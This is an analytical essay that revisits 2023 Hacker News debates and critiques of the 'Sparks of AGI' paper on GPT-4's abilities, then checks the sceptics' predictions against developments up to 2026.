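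Other companies took almost exactly a year to catch up with GPT-4. On 8 March 2024, Willison (2024), in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, counted four models from four companies, all released in the previous four weeks, that scored near or above GPT-4 on benchmarks. PoignardAzur was right, and karmasimida was right about the date. PoignardAzur's reasoning is harder to confirm, because Google, which made one of the four models, had its own researchers, data and chips and would probably have caught up without GPT-4's answers.

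None of those four models had open weights, but Llama 3.1, released four months later, did. cuuupid was therefore wrong on both points. karmasimida was wrong about people running such models themselves, although the largest Llama needs a server full of expensive chips.

chucklenorris has done less well. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all of them are closed. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind. chucklenorris set no deadline, so the prediction could still come true, but it has not after more than three and a half years. Anyone can now download a model much better than the one that chucklenorris complained about not getting. Still, chucklenorris expected "the community" to produce such models, and most of the leading ones have come from well-funded companies such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

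## The reaction to the Sparks paper

Most Hacker News users first encountered GPT-4 on the day it came out. Bubeck's team at Microsoft had already used an unrestricted version for about six months, with access through Microsoft's work on the search engine Bing, according to AIwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023). But the team had not seen the full training data either, which shaped both its method and the complaints about it.

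### Tasks in place of benchmarks

Bubeck explained the method on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023). He thought standard benchmarks were close to useless for GPT-4, because they were too easy for it and the answers might have been in its training data. The files for one benchmark, BIG-bench, included an identifying code to help developers keep them out of training data, but GPT-4 had learned the code. So Bubeck's team made up its own tasks, tried to choose ones that nobody would have posted online, and judged most of the answers itself. The Sparks paper called this approach "somewhat subjective and informal".

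In the best-known task, Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language in which mathematicians make diagrams by typing out shapes and coordinates. He chose a unicorn because his three-year-old daughter loves them. The drawing was crude but had a head, legs, a tail and a horn. Bubeck was "pretty sure" that there was no TikZ unicorn online, though he could not check this against the training data. In a more convincing follow-up test, the team deleted the code for the horn, altered the rest, and asked GPT-4 to put the horn back, which it did. A memorized unicorn would not have been enough, because GPT-4 had to work out from the coordinates which shape was the head.

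In another task, GPT-4 had to explain how to stack a laptop, a bottle, a book, a nail and nine eggs stably. It suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three and putting the laptop on top of them. According to ETCentric's *Microsoft Study*, Peter Lee, who led Microsoft's research division and was one of Bubeck's co-authors, said he "started off being very skeptical" and ended up feeling frustration, annoyance and maybe even fear.

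The researchers also looked for failures. GPT-4 was right only 58% of the time when asked directly for the value of a × b + c × d, where all four numbers had a single digit. When they told it to write down the intermediate steps, it was right every time for numbers up to 40, and 90% of the time for numbers up to 200. They attributed this to the way GPT-4 produces text, one word at a time with no chance to plan ahead or go back. Bubeck's favourite example was a short sum in which GPT-4 had to change one digit to get a different result. It picked a digit more or less at random, failed, and then kept making mistakes in its justification. It also made up information, such as the wrong gate for the McDonald's at Seattle's airport.

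"Sparks of AGI" took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement signed by 52 researchers, which describes a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. An AGI would have these abilities at or above the human level. The paper claimed that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI.

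The word "incomplete" matters because GPT-4 lacked some of what the definition lists. Bubeck said in the podcast that it started every session with no memory of the last one and could not easily learn a new concept. He called it AGI in lower case, and thought it would deserve the capitals if it had memory and learning. Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) quotes a weaker version of the claim, that GPT-4 was "a significant step towards AGI". One could accept that and still deny that GPT-4 was any kind of AGI.

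### A company's paper about its partner's product

Hacker News users knew how their forum tended to react. In the thread about the Sparks paper, one user listed the kinds of comment to expect, starting with the claim that the paper was just an advertisement for Microsoft. Another asked GPT-4 to write a critical comment for the forum and got a fair imitation, including a warning not to mistake "impressive mimicry" for intelligence.

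Microsoft did have an interest, since it had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and built GPT-4 into Bing. One user found it more depressing to think that GPT-4 really was an early AGI, because Microsoft would then be using perhaps the greatest thing humanity had ever made to sell office software subscriptions. Another defended the company, saying that it had behaved badly in the 1990s but that companies respond to incentives and it was now doing good work.

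The commercial interest behind the Sparks paper was a reason to check its results, but outsiders could not do so properly because they did not have the same model. In a talk at MIT that spring, Bubeck said that GPT-4's unicorn drawings had improved for a while during its development, then got worse as OpenAI trained it to be safer. A bad unicorn from the public version therefore did not refute the paper.

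The researchers had toned down their title from "First Contact With an AGI System". A Twitter user found the earlier title in the paper's source files, along with passages the researchers had cut. In the podcast, however, Bubeck called GPT-4 "absolutely superhuman at coding". OpenAI had reported that the model scored below the fifth percentile of Codeforces competitors.

### Marcus and Mowshowitz

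The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the paper a press release "masquerading as science". He wrote that its claim was silly because it was entirely open to interpretation, and asked whether a calculator or Siri could also be an early yet incomplete AGI.

A calculator is a poor comparison because it does only one kind of thing, and the paper's claim was based on GPT-4's breadth. But Marcus was right that the wording is hard to refute. "Sparks of AGI" described GPT-4 as incomplete but did not specify how much a system could lack and still count as an early AGI, so critics could not refute the claim by finding a missing ability.

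Marcus's main objection was the secrecy. Without the training data, he wrote, nobody could seriously test whether GPT-4 was reasoning or remembering. Bubeck's answer to the same problem was that researchers needed new tasks, but Marcus concluded that the public had to take everything on faith. That went too far, because researchers can write new questions after a model's training has ended. But Marcus had also heard from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that OpenAI was starting to add users' experiments to its training data, which would mean that new questions might not stay new for long. Marcus wanted the companies to be forced to disclose more. If they refused, he thought the public should contemplate shutting the projects down.

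The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of AI news, also noted the conflict of interest but did not think it settled anything. He read the paper as advocacy by people who had set out to show that GPT-4 was an early AGI. Their evidence seemed to be mostly tasks that GPT-4 did well, some of which looked easy to him. The paper opens with a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes. The proof is all over the internet, so GPT-4 only had to put it into verse, which it was good at. He suggested that a poem that did not rhyme would have been harder for it.

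Mowshowitz also doubted some of the paper's explanations. The researchers had asked for a poem whose last sentence repeated the first with its words in reverse order, and took GPT-4's failure as a sign that it could not plan. He suspected it simply had trouble with the idea of "reverse". It had made a similar mistake when given software functions that worked backwards, using them as if they worked normally. The paper did not change his mind much in either direction, and he still thought GPT-4 was not close to AGI.

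Marcus's complaint would apply even if every example in the paper were excellent. Mowshowitz's is more useful for judging GPT-4, because readers can use it to decide which results to discount, and it would apply even if OpenAI had published everything.

Readers also checked the mathematics. One Hacker News user objected to the claim in the rhyming proof that multiplying all the primes in a finite list and adding one gives a number with no prime factors, pointing out that 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, which is prime. But the proof assumes that the list contains every prime, and {2, 3} doesn't, so another user was right to defend it. A commenter on Mowshowitz's review attacked GPT-4's proof for a simplified problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proof goes from g(x) > x² and g(x) + g(y) ≤ 2xy to g(y) < y², which looked like nonsense to the commenter until others supplied the missing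 step. If g(y) were at least y², then g(x) + g(y) would be greater than x² + y², which is never less than 2xy because (x − y)² can't be negative. The commenter then called the proof "incomplete" instead of "incorrect".

### The equator question

In the most detailed complaint in the Sparks thread, a user criticized the evidence that GPT-4 had common sense. In one question, a pilot leaves a campsite, flies straight east for precisely 24,901 miles, and arrives back to find a tiger eating the food. GPT-4 has to name the tiger's species, which requires realizing that the camp is on the equator. The user objected that 24,901 miles is the exact length of the equator, and that anyone who searched Wikipedia for the number would get "Equator" as the first result.

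That is a fair criticism. The circle at latitude φ is about 24,901 × cos φ miles long, so the researchers could have given the distance as 12,450 miles, which would put the camp 60 degrees from the equator. GPT-4 could not then have relied on recognizing a famous number and would have had to do some geometry.

The same user added that GPT-4 could call a bear at the North Pole white but had no way of knowing what "white", "bear" or "north" represented. Someone called this preposterous and said a few minutes with GPT-4 would disprove it. Another reply asked what it would mean to know what those words represent. None of them proposed a test, though the first user asked whether anyone was working on one.

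xcorr's *Does GPT-4 have common sense?* (2023) came closer. It compared GPT-4's groupings of everyday objects with plentiful data on how people group the same kinds of things, and found that GPT-4 did not do particularly well. This is better evidence than a riddle about a tiger, because there is a human standard to compare it with. It is still not clear that an unusual way of sorting tools and body parts shows a lack of understanding.

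### Two tests by users

One user in the Sparks thread wrote a short program that did nothing useful, so that the training data was unlikely to contain anything like it. The program sets x to 0 and runs a loop 100 times. Each time, it adds 1 to x if x is more than 50, and 5 otherwise. If x is then exactly 90, it prints the misleading message "X is not 90". The user asked GPT-4 what the program would print, and what it would print if x started at 900.

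Starting from 0, x rises by 5 in each of the first 11 rounds and reaches 55. The eleventh round still adds 5 because x is then exactly 50, not more than 50. After that, x rises by 1 in each of the remaining 89 rounds and ends at 144. It equals 90 once, in round 46, so the program prints its message once. Starting from 900, x only rises, to 1,000, so the program prints nothing.

GPT-4 correctly gave the 11 rounds, the 55, the 89 rounds and the 144. It then wrote that x never becomes 90, though a number that climbs from 55 to 144 in steps of one must pass through 90. Its answer for 900 was correct. The user concluded that models seem impressive largely because they have already seen most of what people ask them. But GPT-4 did the calculation before it missed an obvious consequence. If it had only been looking things up, it should have failed much earlier, since it had presumably never seen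 this program's total either.

The other test comes from the Hacker News discussion of GPT-4's release. In the usual river puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. The goat can't be left with either of the others, so it goes first. Imnimo replaced the wolf with a lion and changed the rules so that the lion, rather than the goat, couldn't be left with either of the others. Now the lion has to go first, because taking the goat would leave the lion with the cabbage. The farmer then goes back for the cabbage, takes the lion back to the starting bank, takes the goat across and finally returns for the lion.

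GPT-4's plan took the goat first. When Imnimo pointed out the mistake, GPT-4 gave the same plan again. Imnimo wrote that either GPT-4 could reason but its memory of the standard puzzle interfered, or what looked like reasoning had been memory all along.

sebzim4500 suggested a way to tell these apart, which was to remove the familiar words. gniv tried it with objects of types C, G and L and got a correct solution that took L first, though gniv did not say which model had written it. dullcrisp noticed that the explanation also mentioned keeping C and G apart, which was not one of the rules. It's worse than that, because the solution leaves C and G alone together on its very first crossing. The model had found the right moves and given a bad reason for them, which doesn't fit either of Imnimo's explanations very well.

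Another user, mritchie712, found that GPT-4 solved the puzzle on its second try when told not to start with the goat. BoiledCabbage skimmed the question, mistook it for the usual puzzle, and nearly posted a correction saying that the goat did go first. gniv also asked the model how to measure 3 litres with a 5-litre jar and a 10-litre jar. This is impossible, because filling, emptying and pouring can only give multiples of 5 litres, but the model gave a supposed solution.

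A single trial of this kind shows that a model can fail or that it can succeed, but gives little evidence of how often. ChatGPT picks its words partly at random, so two people can type the same question and get different answers. If GPT-4 solved a puzzle one time in ten, about one in ten of the people who tried it once would report that it worked. To separate memory from reasoning, someone would have to run the familiar and disguised versions many times each and compare the success rates. The Sparks paper has a similar weakness, since much of its evidence is single answers that the researchers chose to print.

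### "Just a statistical model"

Many users thought that no list of tasks could settle the matter, because GPT-4 was just a statistical model. One user replied that this was like calling people just a bunch of atoms. Another objected that calling a person a bunch of atoms implies nothing about what the atoms can do together, while people who call GPT-4 a statistical model mean that its method limits what it can do. This user compared their argument to saying that a program can't parse a complicated language because it is only a regular-expression engine, a simple tool for matching patterns in text.

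The next reply was that nobody knew of any such ceiling for statistical models, which is the better argument. Mathematicians have proved that a true regular expression can't check whether brackets nested to any depth are properly closed, but the people who dismissed GPT-4 had no comparable proof.

LeanderK explained in the GPT-4 thread that the network does a fixed amount of work before producing each word, so it can't carry out a calculation that needs more steps than that. But it can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue, which is why GPT-4's arithmetic in the Sparks paper improved so much when it showed its working. naasking went further and cited a proof that Transformers are Turing complete, meaning that they could run any computer program with unlimited time and memory.

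stefl14 was not impressed. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, is Turing complete too, and nobody writes modern software in it. What mattered was whether training could *find* the right program. Training works by gradient descent, which changes each parameter slightly in whatever direction reduces the error. This suits smooth problems, stefl14 argued, but algorithms and mathematical proofs are not smooth, since a small change can turn a correct one into rubbish. For such things gradient descent would give a statistical approximation at best.

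jakewins had already brought up an experiment that bears on this. Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard trained a small network on nothing but lists of moves from the board game Othello. They then found that they could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to change a piece, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to match. thomastjeffery replied that the network was only repeating what was in the games: "An LLM does not play games, it plays plays." That is a good line, but nobody had given the network a board. It had worked one out because a board helps to predict moves. thomastjeffery was right about something narrower, though, because predicting which moves are legal is much easier than choosing a winning one.

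### Defining AGI before testing for it

One user in the Sparks thread, tired of the debate, proposed defining AGI first, then challenging an AI to meet the definition, and calling it AGI if it does. The user wrote that what goes on inside its "head" is irrelevant, and that people keep throwing away definitions as soon as a machine satisfies them.

Another user replied that a test can turn out to be a bad one. A machine might pass the Turing test by seeming human in conversation and still fall well short of people in many other ways. The user thought it would be silly to keep calling it AGI because of a promise made beforehand.

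Both sides have a point, and psychologists have not settled the dispute. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes intelligence as hard to define or quantify, and general intelligence as harder still. A sensible compromise is to let people change their test as long as they admit that the old one has been passed. The sceptics of March 2023 proposed several tests to which this rule can be applied.

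### The sceptics' tests in 2026

stefl14's was the clearest. If gradient descent could find algorithms, stefl14 wrote, language models would "push research boundaries in maths and physics", or at least have a good go at ARC, a set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other.

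ARC was the first to be beaten, when OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on it in December 2024 using a great deal of computing power. Chollet did not accept that o3 was AGI, and harder versions of ARC followed. A Hacker News user accused him of backtracking, because in 2019 he had argued that ARC could measure a human-like form of general intelligence.

On 16 October 2026, an internal version of Anthropic's Claude found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT with no human input, Anthropic reported that month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Computer scientists had widely believed that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. The new algorithm disproves this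 belief, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because its exponent grows more slowly than n. OpenAI published its own refutation that month with a machine-checked proof, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. It is hard to think of a less smooth problem, or of a result closer to what stefl14 thought such models could not produce.

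The systems that do this work differently from GPT-4, which started on its answer at once and could not take anything back. They get further training, by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, to reason at length before they reply and to abandon an approach that isn't working. They can also run code, work for hours or days, and divide a job among many copies, and a proof checker can reject a bad argument. Much of this makes up for the lack of planning that Bubeck's team described. So stefl14 may have been right that predicting the next word was not enough by itself. But the later training also works by following gradients, so the broader claim is hard to maintain.

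Another user had asked only for a straightforward logic puzzle that the model "provably" had not seen before. An open problem meets the "provably" unseen condition better than any invented puzzle could, because nobody had the answer to put in the training data. But it isn't quite a straightforward logic puzzle, and a system that can prove a new theorem may still fail a simple river-crossing puzzle.

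Bubeck had also set a test, which was to discover new mathematics. In the podcast he said that GPT-4 could not do this, and that a system that did would leave "no ambiguity". He wondered what would happen if GPT-5 proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed, in a form that a computer could check but no human could understand. A proof made with AI arrived in November 2026. Later systems have therefore met a standard that, by Bubeck's account, GPT-4 did not.

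One sceptic in the Sparks thread felt that feeding a machine the entire internet was cheating, and that a real AGI would learn from only as much data as a person takes in over a lifetime. The leading language models still don't meet that standard, because they train on far more text than anyone could read. Bubeck thought the comparison missed the point, because he saw training as closer to evolution than to one person's education. If he is right, a model's training data should be compared with everything that went into producing a human brain, which nobody has a good way of measuring.
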